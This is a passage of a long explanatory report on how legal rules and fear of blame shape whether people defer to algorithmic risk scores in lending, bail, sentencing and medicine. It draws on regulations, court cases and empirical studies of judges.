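Under Regulation B, which implements the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses an application must give the specific, principal reasons or tell the applicant she can ask for them. It can't just say she didn't reach the qualifying score. The woman who needed 600 and got 580 therefore has a right to know which factors counted against her, however complex the model is.

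The reasons can still lack detail. The official commentary on Regulation B allows a lender to write "length of residence" without explaining why it mattered. If the lender's records wrongly show an unpaid debt, a notice that mentions overdue debts gives the applicant something to check, but she may have to find out which debt the lender meant.

Regulation B doesn't require a human to take part in credit decisions. An American lender can automate every refusal and comply, provided the reasons it states are the ones that led to the refusal. Stating the true reasons could even be easier with an automated system than with a loan officer, who may not know why an application made her uneasy.

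European law gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision, which is what OQ wanted from SCHUFA. In a 2025 case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the CJEU held that a company must explain how it used a person's data in a way they can understand, and that a complicated formula isn't enough. A company that claims a trade secret must show the disputed information to the regulator or court, which weighs the secret against the person's right to an explanation.

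### Overseers who can do the job

Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems, which include AI for credit assessment and law enforcement, so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. These requirements are in the text as amended to July 2026, which the European Commission's *Article 14* page reproduces. According to the Commission's guidelines, the institution that uses the system must choose overseers with the competence, training and authority for the work.

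These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start for credit and law enforcement on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that delayed them came into force six days earlier, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The National Law Review gives the new date for these uses as 2 December 2027. For AI built into products such as medical devices, the duties start on 2 August 2028. A European bank in December 2026 therefore has to obey Article 22 of the GDPR but not yet Article 14 of the AI Act.

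Article 14 also requires developers to enable overseers "to remain aware" of automation bias. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that it is hard to set clear standards for whether an overseer recognises this bias, or whether oversight is effective. A bank could give its loan officers an afternoon of training and a quiz on automation bias and still not know whether they would notice a badly wrong score.

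The training also wouldn't help people who defer because they fear blame, such as the school therapist or a doctor worried about a malpractice claim. Article 14 lets both override the system, but it doesn't mention the fear that stops them.

Article 14 is more specific about remote biometric identification. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for police and border control. The second person helps if the two check the match independently, but not if both assume that the computer is right.

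The rules for judges rely mostly on personal responsibility. The October 2025 version of the guidance for judges in England and Wales holds them responsible for everything issued in their name. It accepts AI for jobs such as summarising long documents but advises against using it for legal analysis. According to the guidance, judges don't generally have to describe the research behind a judgment, so a losing party might never learn that the judge consulted a chatbot.

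### What a signature proves

Suppose an insurer's software recommends 1,000 denials in a month, and a licensed doctor signs them all, spending a minute on each. She can open every patient's file and reverse any recommendation. In California, the insurer could point out that a doctor made every determination, as the law requires. But the law also requires her to consider each patient's history, and her signature doesn't show whether she did. A European lender with a similar arrangement could show that its loan officers are trained and free to override the score, but that wouldn't show that any of them had ever done so.

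Most of these rules require a person with certain qualifications or powers, which an inspector can check from an organisation chart. Their weakness is that few require anyone to check whether that person ever disagrees with the machine. The scholar Ben Green has criticised human oversight rules on similar grounds.

EU law on screening airline passengers demands more of the reviewer. A computer checks passenger records for possible links to terrorism and serious crime, and a person has to review each match before the authorities take adverse legal action. In a 2022 case that the Commission's guidelines discuss, the CJEU required reviewers to use objective criteria to decide whether a match concerns someone who might be involved in such crimes. Written criteria make it possible for someone else to detect a reviewer's mistakes.

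The SCHUFA ruling comes closest to testing whether people disagree with the algorithm, because the court considered what banks do after a low score. But the refusal rate can't show why the loan officers agreed with the score. If the insurer's doctor reverses none of the 1,000 denials, either the software made no mistakes that month or she missed them, and most of these laws don't require the insurer to find out which.

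## Work out how blame will change the decision-maker's choice

A judge can be legally free to override a risk score and still be afraid to do it. *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, by Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy, quotes a 2021 scenario in which the law professor Harry Surden explains why. A judge releases a defendant who has a high risk score, and the defendant commits another crime. Anyone who opens the file can see that she set aside a precise-looking number that seemed to predict it. If she had followed the score, she could have pointed to it in her defence. Surden concludes that adopting the recommendation is "the safer route for the judge".

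It is safer for her whether or not the defendant was dangerous. As the Tuolumne County chart showed, many people with the highest score are not arrested, so a judge could release one of them for good reasons and be unlucky.

### The mistake that nobody can point to

If a judge releases 100 defendants who each have a 15 percent chance of committing a crime, about 15 will offend. Each of them can be traced to a file she signed, and some will have victims. If she jails all 100 instead, about 85 people who would not have offended will sit in jail, but nobody can tell which 85, because the other 15 can also insist that they would have stayed out of trouble.

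People usually complain about detention because the jail is full or expensive. They tend to complain to the sheriff or the county, and rarely about one judge's decision to detain one man. Similarly, a manager can trace defaults to a loan officer, but not needless refusals.

### A judge who counts only her own losses

Albright builds this asymmetry into a model of how a judge decides. The judge chooses between money bail and release without money, and money bail only sometimes keeps the defendant in jail. The arithmetic is easier if money bail always means detention. The model also assumes that the judge can lose only reputation, so its "liability" means blame, not damages.

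1. If the judge detains the defendant, she pays a small cost whatever he would have done. Call it 1.
2. If she releases him and he behaves, she pays nothing.
3. If she releases him and he offends, she pays for a visible mistake. Call that 10.
4. If p is the chance that he offends, releasing him costs her p × 10 on average. She detains him when p × 10 is more than 1, which means when p is above 0.10.

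This calculation is the same as the threshold rule for society, except that it counts the harm a mistake does to the judge instead of the harm it does to everyone. The numbers here and below are illustrative, because nobody has measured how much a mistake harms a judge.

If a tool advises her to release a defendant who then offends, she can say that she followed the advice. Albright cites reports of judges in New York City who told their courtrooms that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. If this excuse halves the blame, from 10 to 5, her threshold rises to 1 ÷ 5, or 0.20.

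If the tool advises detention and she releases him anyway, the file shows that she took an unnecessary risk. Suppose this doubles the blame to 20. Her threshold then falls to 1 ÷ 20, or 0.05.

| The tool's advice | Her cost if he offends after release | She detains above | Defendant at 7% | Defendant at 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10% | Released | Detained |
| Release | 5 | 20% | Released | Released |
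| Detain | 20 | 5% | Detained | Detained |

The percentages for the two defendants are the judge's own estimates after she has considered the score. The tool's advice changes her decisions without changing those estimates. She thinks the first man has a 7 percent chance of offending, but she jails him because her expected loss is 1.4 if she releases him against the tool's advice and 1 if she jails him. Without a tool, she would have jailed the second man, because her expected loss from releasing him would have been 1.5. With advice to release, that loss falls to 0.75, so she releases him.

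### When the pressure helps

Both men should go home under the social threshold of 0.40 from the earlier example. Without a tool, the judge uses her private threshold of 0.10, so she jails everyone whose risk is between 0.10 and 0.40, and all of those detentions do more harm than good.

Advice to release corrects part of this. With it, she releases people whose risk of offending is between 10 and 20 percent, but still jails those between 20 and 40 percent. To raise her threshold to 0.40, the advice would have to reduce the blame from 10 to 2.5. Reducing it to 1 would go too far, because her threshold would then be 1 and she would follow a recommendation to release a man she thought almost certain to offend.

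Advice to detain pushes her further in the wrong direction, from 0.10 to 0.05. Jailing the man at 7 percent is over-deference, because all her evidence favours releasing him. She also defers when she releases the man at 15 percent, but in that case the fear of blame leads her to the right decision.

The result depends on which way the judge already leaned. Suppose the sheriff rings her whenever the jail is full, so the downside to her of detaining someone is 6. Her threshold without a tool is then 0.60, and she releases people she should detain. Advice to detain that doubles the blame would lower her threshold to 0.30, which is closer to 0.40 than 0.60 was.

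So a court should find out whether its judges are too harsh or too lenient before it decides what the tool will recommend. If judges are already too cautious, the tool should recommend release or make no recommendation. This is a good argument for APPR's rule against recommending detention in its release charts. The rule only solves part of the problem, though, because in Surden's scenario a high number in the file is enough to embarrass the judge, even without a recommendation to detain.

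### The Milwaukee score that nobody used

On 21 November 2021, Darrell Brooks drove an SUV through a Christmas parade in Waukesha, Wisconsin, killing six people and injuring more than 60. Ten days earlier he had posted $1,000 bail in Milwaukee County, where prosecutors accused him of running over a woman with the same car. TMJ4's *Waukesha suspect's assessment peppered with red flags* reports that his PSA scores were 6 out of 6 for the risk of a new crime and 4 out of 6 for missing court, and that he had enough points for the violence flag.

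In its *Statement on Darrell Brooks and the criminal complaints* (2021), released the day after the parade, the Milwaukee County District Attorney's Office called its own bail request "inappropriately low" and inconsistent with the risk assessment. Activists petitioned the governor to remove the district attorney, John Chisholm, according to WPR's *Group files petition oust Milwaukee district attorney over bail*. Cedric Cornwall, the court commissioner who set the bail, was only filling in for a colleague on vacation. The court moved him to non-criminal cases indefinitely, according to TMJ4's *Court commissioner who set bail for Waukesha parade suspect reassigned*.

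Legislators reacted too, with a proposal for a minimum bail of $10,000 for anyone previously convicted of a felony or a violent misdemeanor (Amari, 2022, *Wisconsin debates cash bail changes in wake of Waukesha parade tragedy*). Amari also reports that 98 percent of the people Milwaukee County released to pretrial supervision whose cases ended in 2017 had not committed a new violent crime, but that figure attracted much less attention.

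Albright cites Milwaukee as anecdotal evidence that departing from a recommendation makes a mistake worse for the person who made it. The case is weaker evidence than it first appears, because the prosecutor doesn't seem to have overridden a recommendation. Chisholm told county supervisors that the assessment wasn't in the computer system. According to WPR's *'There are no excuses'*, the prosecutor was in the middle of a jury trial, with two dozen other felony cases to review, when she saw an earlier bail of $500 and doubled it. FOX6 News' *Darrell Brooks trial* gives a slightly different explanation, that she failed to look at the assessment because she was overloaded.

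FOX6 News' *Darrell Brooks freed on bail before parade, no record of hearing* reports that the court has no recording of the hearing, so it may never be clear whether Cornwall considered the score. There is no good evidence that anyone weighed the score and rejected it, but it still became evidence against the people involved.

The criticism is even stranger because, as Amari explains, Wisconsin's constitution then allowed judges to set the amount of bail based only on whether the defendant would return to court. They could consider public safety when they chose other conditions, such as an ankle monitor. Cornwall wasn't supposed to use the most damning number in the file, the 6 for a new crime, when choosing the amount, so an official who follows the law carefully can still look reckless afterwards.

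The case also contradicts part of Albright's model. In her full version, a judge loses nothing if a defendant posts money bail and then offends, because the public sees that she was right to be harsh. Money bail would then be an attractive way to avoid blame. If it kept only half of defendants in jail, the judge's loss from imposing it would be 0.5 instead of 1, and she would impose it on anyone with a risk above 0.05. But Brooks posted money bail, and the officials who requested and set it got no credit for doing so. The public seems to judge harshness in hindsight, and $1,000 looked lenient after six deaths.

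### The New Jersey mother who blamed the algorithm

In April 2017, New Jersey police arrested Jules Black for illegally possessing a gun, and a judge released him the next day. Three days after his release, according to the charges, Black shot and killed 26-year-old Christian Rodgers. Black pleaded not guilty. WHYY's *Mother of slain N.J. man blames computer program for his shooting* reports that the state's system, which uses the PSA, had recommended that Black check in weekly with court staff. Rodgers's mother, June, blamed the algorithm and sued the governor, other officials and the foundation that had developed the PSA.

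This is roughly what the model predicts when a judge follows advice to release someone, since some of the blame went to the tool. But the judge had another excuse. In New Jersey a judge can detain a defendant only if the prosecutor asks, and this prosecutor hadn't. Nobody can tell how much the recommendation protected the judge from blame and how much the lack of a request did.

The courts refused to hold the foundation responsible. In *Rodgers v. Laura and John Arnold Foundation* (2019), the U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey dismissed the claim because the PSA is information and guidance, not a product. It added that judges have complete discretion to reject the recommendation, which made it hard to argue that the tool had caused the death. In *June Rodgers v. Christopher Christie*, Krause (2020), writing for the appeals court, agreed that the PSA isn't a product and left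 the question of causation open.

A judge who follows the tool may therefore escape some public anger, but on the district court's reasoning the decision is still legally hers. Whether that matters to her depends on whether she worries about public anger or about her legal responsibility.

WHYY also reports that after the killing, the state judiciary changed the system to recommend detention for anyone charged with a serious gun crime. In the model, the recommendation is fixed, but the people who write recommendations can also be blamed, and they may respond as a frightened judge does. With the illustrative numbers, the change would lower a judge's threshold for detaining a gun defendant from 0.20 to 0.05. A judge who puts a man's risk at 15 percent would release him before the change and detain him after it, even if she had learned nothing new about him.

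The judiciary may have had other evidence for the change. One killing would be a poor reason to move a cut-off, because New Jersey released about 18,000 people on non-monetary conditions in the first half of 2017, according to June Rodgers's complaint.

### The Charlotte killing, with no score in dispute

In August 2025, a man stabbed Iryna Zarutska, a 23-year-old Ukrainian refugee, to death on a light-rail train in Charlotte, North Carolina. Prosecutors charged DeCarlos Brown Jr. with her murder. Police had arrested him that January for misusing the 911 emergency line, and a magistrate, Teresa Stokes, had released him on his written promise to return to court. The Washington Times' *House GOP seeks removal North Carolina judge released murder suspect* reports that Brown had been arrested at least 14 times since 2011 and had served five years in prison for robbery.

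House Republicans called for Stokes's removal. In a Justice Department press release, Attorney General Pamela Bondi called the murder "a direct result of failed soft-on-crime policies". The critics pointed to Brown's criminal record, which was enough to make Stokes's decision look like a mistake without a risk score. They blamed her even though the January charge was a misdemeanor and a defendant held on it might well have been free again by the time of the killing, seven months later.

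The state legislature responded with Iryna's Law, which took effect on 1 December 2025. The law sets stricter bond rules for violent offenders and a new procedure for ordering mental health evaluations, according to Jones's *Mecklenburg County District Attorney Spencer Merriweather discusses Iryna's Law, public safety* (2026). By July 2026, North Carolina's jails held nearly 23,000 people, about 3,400 (17.5 percent) more than a year before. Public Radio East's *Greene County jail among the most overcrowded in North Carolina* (2026) reports that this was the largest annual increase since the state began keeping records in 1986.

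It is unclear how many of them are in jail because of the law. According to WHQR's *New report links rising North Carolina jail populations to Iryna's Law* (2026), the Southern Coalition for Social Justice, an advocacy group, attributes the rise to the law and argues that it keeps people accused of less serious crimes in jail because they can't afford bail. Sheriffs also blame slow courts, population growth and gaps in mental health care, according to WFAE's *More than one-third of NC jails have exceeded capacity this year* (2026).

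Supporters say the law keeps dangerous people off the streets, and that may be true for some of the 3,400, but nobody can identify the others. People can see the overcrowding, though. WFAE reports that in mid-July Charlotte's jail held 2,146 people in a space meant for 1,904, with hundreds sleeping on the floor. The sheriff has to deal with that, not the magistrate who sets the next bond.

Removing a risk score from Charlotte's courts wouldn't have prevented any of this. If a court excludes its tool because judges fear blame, they will probably still fear it afterward. If the tool had mostly been advising release, they will probably also be harsher without it.

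None of the three cases exactly matches Surden's scenario, in which a judge sees a high score, knowingly overrides it and suffers for it. They also became famous because somebody died. They show that officials can face severe blame after a release, but not how often that happens or whether it changed any judge's later decisions.

### What would prove the model wrong

In Albright's model, the judge cares only about her reputation, which is surely false of most real judges. But the prediction still holds if she also hates jailing harmless people. If that raises the penalty she attaches to detention from 1 to 3, her threshold is 0.30 without a tool, and advice to detain that doubles the blame still lowers it to 0.15. Only a judge who was indifferent to blame would be unaffected.

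Assuming that all misconduct brings the judge the same blame is a more serious simplification. She would be blamed far less for a missed court date than for a killing. If being blamed for a killing is 1,000 times as bad for her as detaining someone, she has a reason to detain anyone whose chance of killing someone is above 1 in 1,000, however likely he is to turn up for trial. Her fear may then have little to do with the outcomes the tool predicts.

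The most important assumption is that a recommendation changes how much blame the judge gets. Ozer and colleagues tested this with survey experiments on three representative American samples. Respondents read about a judge who gave probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then killed a pedestrian. In some versions an algorithm had recommended probation, in others prison, and in others the judge had decided alone.

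In the first two samples, people blamed the judge slightly more when she had followed the algorithm than when she had decided alone, contrary to the model's assumption. They also blamed her slightly more when she had defied the algorithm than when she had decided alone, but no more than when she had followed it. These differences had no effect on whether people would vote for her, and they didn't appear in the third sample.

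That is a real problem for the numbers 5 and 20, at least as a description of the general public. It doesn't refute the model, because a judge acts on the blame she expects, and a short survey doesn't reproduce the pressure of a newspaper campaign or an election opponent. Respondents who trusted experts more did blame the judge more for defying the algorithm, and her colleagues and superiors may resemble them. But if judges learned that the public doesn't blame them more for defying the tool, believed it, and kept following the tool as before, fear of public blame would explain their behavior poorly.

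Judges' decisions provide another test of the blame model. If a recommendation affects a judge only by informing her, it should have no effect when it repeats a risk level she already knows. Kentucky's law came close to creating that situation, and the increase in lenient decisions there fits the blame model better. The increase would also fit judges who wanted to do what the legislature asked, or who wanted to avoid the effort of giving a reason for rejecting the recommendation.

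Researchers could separate these explanations by comparing judges who face an election soon with judges who are about to retire. A retiring judge has less to lose from a scandal, so if blame is the cause, a recommendation should change her decisions less. If it changes both groups' decisions equally, the cause is probably something else.

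## What bail courts show about blame and recommendations

A risk score can change a judge's decision by giving her information about the defendant, or by changing what will happen to her if she is wrong. These effects are usually hard to separate in court records, because most courts introduce a score and the advice based on it at the same time. Kentucky introduced them separately, so its 2011 bail law is an unusually good test of whether the advice has an effect of its own.

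### Kentucky's judges get advice about scores they already had

Albright studied about 131,000 first bail decisions from 18 March 2011 to 30 June 2013. Throughout, court officers used the same twelve-question checklist and gave judges a rating of low, moderate or high risk. On 8 June 2011, a recommendation in the new law took effect that judges not require money bail from low- and moderate-risk defendants. The law included no recommendation for high-risk defendants.

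Suppose a judge had one defendant with 10 points in May and another with 10 points in July. Both count as moderate risk. The only difference in July was that the state wanted her to release the defendant without money bail. If advice works only by informing judges, that shouldn't have changed her decision.

Release without money rose by 15 percentage points among low- and moderate-risk defendants, from 31 percent to about 46 percent. (One table in the study gives slightly higher figures, 142,466 cases and a rise of 16 points.) Albright used high-risk defendants as the comparison group. Their rate of release without money barely changed, though it would have risen too if judges had simply become more lenient that summer.

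The law also required police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many minor offences. That could have changed who appeared before a judge, so Albright left those offences out of the data.

The increase appeared at every score from 0 to 13. At a score of 0, release without money rose by about 15 percentage points from a base of 60 percent. At 13, it rose by 10 points from a base of 18 percent, a much larger relative increase. Judges still required money in more than half of the cases where the law advised against it.

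### Separating the advice from the risk label

The law also required the phone call to include the risk level, which had previously been optional. Some judges may therefore have been hearing the risk level for the first time, and the risk level alone might have made them more lenient.

To deal with this, Albright compared people just below and just above each of the scale's two cut-offs. She estimated how much more often judges released the lower-scoring group without money bail.

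| Cut-off | What changes at the line | Gap before the law | Gap after the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between 5 and 6 points | The label, from low to moderate | 7.9 points | 9.9 points |
| Between 13 and 14 points | The label, from moderate to high, and after June 2011 the advice | 6.5 points | 12.7 points |

The gap at the upper cut-off existed before judges received any advice, partly because "high risk" sounds worse than "moderate risk". Defendants just above the line were also more likely to have a felony conviction. Subtracting the old gap from the new one leaves 6.2 percentage points. Among people who scored 14, judges released 16 percent without requiring money, so the advice raised that rate by about 40 percent for people near the line.

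The lower cut-off shows how much of this could come from judges newly hearing the label, because the advice is the same on both sides of it and only the label can produce a gap. The old gap was about 80 percent of the new one, which suggests that judges were already using the risk level in about 80 percent of cases.

In the other 20 percent, the label may have been new. The label's effect at the upper cut-off was at most about 8 points (6.5 ÷ 0.8), so it could account for at most 1.6 of the 6.2 points (0.2 × 8). The advice itself therefore had an effect of between 4.6 and 6.2 points, or roughly 30 to 40 percent.

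This range accounts for greater use of the scores but not for random variation. Albright had less than three months of data from before the law, and the estimates for that period are noisy. The 80 percent figure also assumes that judges used the labels equally often at both cut-offs.

A second, simpler check doesn't need those assumptions. About 7 percent of the cases involved people arrested for a misdemeanor who had none of the checklist's risk factors. Judges could see that these people were low risk without a label, yet their rate of release without money bail still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66 percent.

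### Whether blame was the reason

Albright had no data on who blamed judges or what judges were afraid of. She inferred that blame played a role because new information couldn't explain the results. Judges might also have been doing what the legislature asked, or avoiding the small effort of giving a reason.

The treatment of defendants with no risk factors makes the blame explanation a little less convincing. Before the law took effect, judges required money from a third of them, although they were very unlikely to do anything that would embarrass a judge. Judges probably made some of those demands out of habit, and a new law can break a habit without changing who gets blamed. But a judge who mainly fears the rare case in which a released defendant kills someone may be nervous about releasing anyone.

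The source of the advice matters too. Kentucky's recommendation was in a statute, and judges swear to uphold the law. A hospital shouldn't expect its doctors to respond as strongly to recommendations from a vendor's software.

Albright cites an older study with a similar result. In 2012, Bushway, Owens and Piehl examined cases in which someone had miscalculated the recommended sentence under official guidelines. They found that recommendations that were too high or too low still affected the sentences. An arithmetic error contains no information about the offender, so the recommendation itself must have influenced the judges. But they could have followed it either because they trusted it or because they were afraid to depart from it.

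She also describes David Hausman's 2024 study of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which decides whether to detain people while their immigration cases are pending. After ICE's risk tool stopped recommending release, release rates fell by 50 percent. That would fit officers fearing blame for releases once they could no longer point to a recommendation. However, the tool's predictions changed at the same time, so officers may have been responding to higher risk ratings. They may also have taken the end of release recommendations as a sign of what their bosses wanted.

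### Judges who are about to face voters

*Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) studies bail judges who had the same kind of algorithmic advice throughout but faced more public scrutiny at some times than others. It compares 17 judges up for re-election in 2017 with 38 colleagues who weren't, using 38,953 cases from November 2016 to July 2019. The two groups of judges had similar defendants, and the algorithm recommended detaining 20 percent of the defendants in each group.

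Just before the election, the judges on the ballot became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards, and pretrial misconduct changed little.

Angelova and colleagues plot these changes in their online appendix but don't state their size. Over the whole period, the judges on the ballot released 68 percent of the people the algorithm recommended detaining. One defendant in five got such a recommendation, so each 10-point fall in that release rate would mean two more people in jail for every 100 cases.

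The timing is hard to explain without politics. An approaching election makes a scandal more damaging to a judge, but it doesn't make an algorithm more accurate or give her new information about a defendant. The Kentucky study lacks this kind of evidence.

The election study has the opposite gap. Defendants with high scores also get recommendations to detain, so a nervous judge who became harsher towards everyone who looked dangerous would seem to be following the algorithm. She might have jailed the same people after seeing only their criminal records. To show that recommendations change decisions because judges fear blame, researchers would need to compare how judges facing election treat similar defendants with and without a recommendation.

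The extra detentions may have prevented some misconduct even though the overall rate changed little. Suppose judges jailed two more people in every 100, and one in four of them would otherwise have missed court or been rearrested. Misconduct would fall by half a case per 100 defendants, which would be hard to detect with 17 judges. Still, the small change is evidence against the hope that public scrutiny makes judges use an algorithm better, and Angelova and colleagues conclude that competitive partisan elections don't have this effect.

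The 68 percent figure also counts against the idea that judges are generally too scared to defy a score. It includes people who got out at any point before their case ended, so some of them may have spent time in jail first. Still, most of the people the algorithm recommended detaining got out before trial, whether or not their judge was on the ballot.

### Voters may not assign the blame that judges expect

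Survey experiments by Ozer and colleagues, about a case in which a drunk driver on probation kills a pedestrian, suggest that following advice doesn't protect judges from blame, even if that is why they follow it.

The first two samples had 923 and 1,842 respondents, who rated the judge's blame from 1 to 10. Compared with a judge who decided alone, blame rose by about 9 percent of the scale when the judge followed an algorithm's advice to grant probation, and by about 6 percent when he rejected its advice to imprison the driver. Both increases are less than one point. Respondents also blamed the algorithm when it recommended probation, but this didn't reduce the blame they put on the judge.

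Advice from an experienced probation officer had much the same effect as advice from an algorithm, so the public doesn't seem to treat algorithms as a special kind of excuse.

A third sample of 1,423 people gives some hints about why. Respondents who thought the judge should have relied more on his own judgment blamed him more for following the algorithm, though Ozer and colleagues acknowledge that the statistical analysis behind this result is fragile. Respondents who trusted experts most put about 33 percent more blame on a judge who defied the algorithm than those who trusted experts least did, but only a minority trusted experts enough to blame him more than a judge who had no advice.

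These results don't settle whether a judge has reason to fear releasing people. Every respondent read about a release that ended in a death. Without a case in which a judge jailed a harmless man, the experiments couldn't compare the blame for the two kinds of mistake, as a judge has to do when deciding whether to release someone.

A few neutral sentences in a survey also cannot reproduce the effect of a campaign advert that shows the defendant's score and the victim's photograph every night for a month.

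Judges also learn what to fear from the cases that become famous. Suppose a judge releases 1,000 people a year and one in 5,000 goes on to kill someone. She should expect one such case every five years. She'll also remember the releases by her colleagues that made the news, though most never do.

### What judges say about the newspapers

*Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (Esthappan, 2024) provides more direct evidence of what judges expect. Esthappan interviewed 27 judges in four large American criminal courts between July 2022 and July 2023, and watched 50 hours of bail hearings in one of them. Judges in two of the courts stood for re-election.

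Several judges said the news media was a major source of fear. Judges in one court had a rule, named after the local newspaper, to avoid any decision that might put them in it the next day. Another judge called releasing someone who then hurts a person the worst nightmare, and said of such news stories, "that could have been any of us".

Some judges used the score to deflect blame. One admitted that when a victim wanted a defendant locked up, he sometimes cited the risk assessment to justify a different decision. In the court Esthappan observed, most hearings began with a statement that a validated risk assessment guided the judge's decisions. When the score didn't support the decision they wanted, judges would say they were ruling "despite" the score and give their own reason.

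For example, one judge said she routinely dismissed scores she thought were too high, such as that of a 62-year-old who was caught with a tenth of a gram of crack and scored high because of a long criminal history. Esthappan later watched the same judge detain a defendant with a low score because he had used a high-capacity magazine; the tool didn't count weapons. Both decisions might well have been right, but she didn't defer to the score in either case.

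Esthappan found that judges face political risk if they release someone despite a high-risk score and the person offends, but not if they are harsher than the score suggests. He emphasises that judges use scores to justify harsh decisions. The judge who used a score to resist a victim's demand seems to have used it to justify a lenient one.

The interviews show that the fear exists, even if Ozer and colleagues are right that the public would blame the judge about equally either way. They can't show how often the fear changed a decision, because the interviewees were volunteers describing their own behaviour.

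One judge said he normally looked for the reasons behind a high score, but found the score most useful when he had just run into court and hadn't read the file. He was relying on it to save time, which is probably closer to automation bias than to fear of blame.

### The effect wears off in Kentucky

Stevenson (2018), in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, had already studied the 2011 Kentucky law, using more than one million criminal cases. She looked at the whole reform, including the requirement to consider scores, and followed it for longer than Albright did.

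The Intercept (2020) reports that release without money bail rose by 13 percentage points after the law took effect. More than half of that gain had disappeared by the start of 2016. Stevenson says judges were going back to their old ways.

Albright's data end in June 2013, so her estimate covers roughly the first two years of the advice. Kentucky switched to the PSA the next month, and the later decline happened partly under that tool. Even so, a court that expects a new recommendation to produce a lasting 15-point change will probably be disappointed.

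If following the tool's advice had reliably protected judges from blame, they would have had a reason to keep following it. But according to Esthappan, Stevenson found that judges used the tool less as the court administration's early support for it faded. That looks more like compliance with a new policy than a steady effort to protect their reputations. Alternatively, judges may have hoped at first that the advice would protect them, then learned that critics blamed them anyway.

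Stevenson found that judges changed their bail decisions significantly, but the number of people who got out of jail before trial rose only slightly. Many defendants who no longer had to pay would presumably have found the money and been released anyway. Missed court dates and pretrial crime also increased. Some increase is expected whenever a court releases more people, and whether the additional releases were worth it depends on the weights discussed earlier.

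The law's effect on racial gaps is less clear. Stevenson found no effect. An earlier version of the Kentucky recommendation study, Albright (2023), found that the advice widened the gap in lenient bail between Black and white defendants with identical risk scores, in favor of white defendants, because judges differed in how closely they followed it. The 2025 version leaves this result out. Stevenson and Albright may be measuring different gaps.

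### Virginia's judges follow their own views

A policy brief by Stevenson and Doleac (2018) examined Kentucky and Virginia together and argued that the effects of risk assessment tools depend crucially on how judges use them. Virginia gives judges a risk assessment at sentencing. In *Judging Risk*, Garrett and Monahan found that judges' use of risk assessment varied widely and that their attitudes to it were divided.

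*Ghosting the Machine* (Pruss, 2023) summarises research on how a risk assessment tool affected the sentencing of young people in Virginia. If judges had followed the tool, young people would have received longer sentences, because youth raises the predicted risk. Judges systematically departed from it, which prevented some of that increase. They may have thought that a 19-year-old deserves less punishment than a 40-year-old for the same crime.

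But judges with this freedom also sentenced Black defendants more harshly than other defendants with the same score, so a judge who departs from a score isn't necessarily correcting it.

### Pennsylvania's judges ignore the tool

Pruss also did her own study in Pennsylvania, where courts introduced a sentencing tool in July 2020. She interviewed 23 people, 15 of them judges. Only two of the judges regularly looked at the tool's output, and neither could remember it changing a decision. One judge phoned a supervisor during the interview because they didn't believe their county had such a tool.

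The tool adds up points for facts such as age and earlier convictions, but judges never see the total. For people at low or high risk, the sentencing form is marked "Additional Information", a recommendation that the judge order a background report. For everyone else, it is marked "NA". The state's sentencing commission removed the more informative parts after years of public criticism.

Judges had little use for the tool. Its label is the same for the safest defendants and the most dangerous ones, so a judge who took it as a warning would misjudge every low-risk person who got it. A report could take 60 days or longer, and in the largest counties it mostly contained facts that a judge could learn by talking to the defendant. Judges also already had settled habits about when to order a report. The commission's own analysis found that the tool had no effect on sentencing.

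Some judges objected to risk scores in general, and one said they were "elected to be a judge, not a robot". But Pruss argues that distrust of algorithms wasn't the main reason judges ignored this tool, because most of them wanted more data at sentencing, and even enthusiasts for other risk tools ignored it. Only 17 percent of the judges she approached agreed to talk. Those who did were probably more interested in risk tools than average, so actual use may be even lower.

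Fear of blame would have given judges in Pennsylvania little reason to defer to the form, which contained no number that a reporter could quote and no recommendation to imprison or release anyone. A judge who ignored it did not risk having to explain why she had freed someone with a score of 6 out of 6.

### When judges follow the advice

The contrast between Kentucky and Pennsylvania suggests that advice has more effect when it concerns the decision the judge is about to make and someone presents it to her each time. Kentucky's judges heard a bail recommendation while they were setting bail, and had to say something to reject it. In Pennsylvania, judges had a form with a box about a report, but several couldn't find the box and many didn't want the report.

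When judges say they usually follow a risk tool, it may be hard to tell why. Esthappan cites a 2019 national survey by DeMichele and colleagues in which 63 percent of judges said they always or often agreed with pretrial risk scores, while 79 percent said their decisions were always or often consistent with the tool's recommendations. So at least 16 percent must often decide as the tool recommends without often agreeing with its scores. Some of them may be deferring to the tool, while others may reach the same decision for their own reasons.

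A judge's agreement with a score can also mislead in the other direction. Esthappan cites research showing that court officers sometimes adjust what they enter into a tool until the score fits their own view of the case, so a judge who follows that score is partly following the officer.

Judges seem to feel the most pressure to follow advice to detain when a mistake would be especially damaging to them, as it is just before an election. They can ignore advice to release with little political risk, which may be one reason the effect in Kentucky faded, although the loss of official support could also explain it.

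A court that looks only at its yearly average could therefore miss the problem. If judges override most recommendations to detain in an ordinary month but follow nearly all of them in October of an election year, the average will still make the judges look independent, even though people recommended for detention in October were much more likely to be detained.

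## What malpractice liability does to doctors who disagree with AI

A doctor who misses a cancer may have to defend herself before a jury. If the patient's file shows that an AI flagged the cancer and she disagreed, her lawyer will have to explain why. Researchers have tried to measure how much the disagreement hurts her defence, mostly by asking people to imagine they are deciding the case.

### What the patient has to prove

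A doctor isn't liable just because her patient came to harm. According to *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026), a patient in the United States or Germany generally has to show that the doctor owed a duty of care, that she breached it, and that the breach caused the injury. A doctor breaches her duty when her work falls below the standard of care. That standard used to be whatever doctors customarily did, but it has moved towards what a competent doctor would have done in the same circumstances.

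A radiologist who misses a faint bleed on a brain scan isn't negligent if most careful radiologists would have missed it too, even if the patient suffered badly. An AI flag complicates this, because those radiologists might have found the bleed with that warning.

In US malpractice trials, a lay jury usually decides after hearing from experts hired by each side. German courts appoint an independent medical expert, whose opinion often determines the outcome.

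### The prediction that doctors would avoid unusual advice

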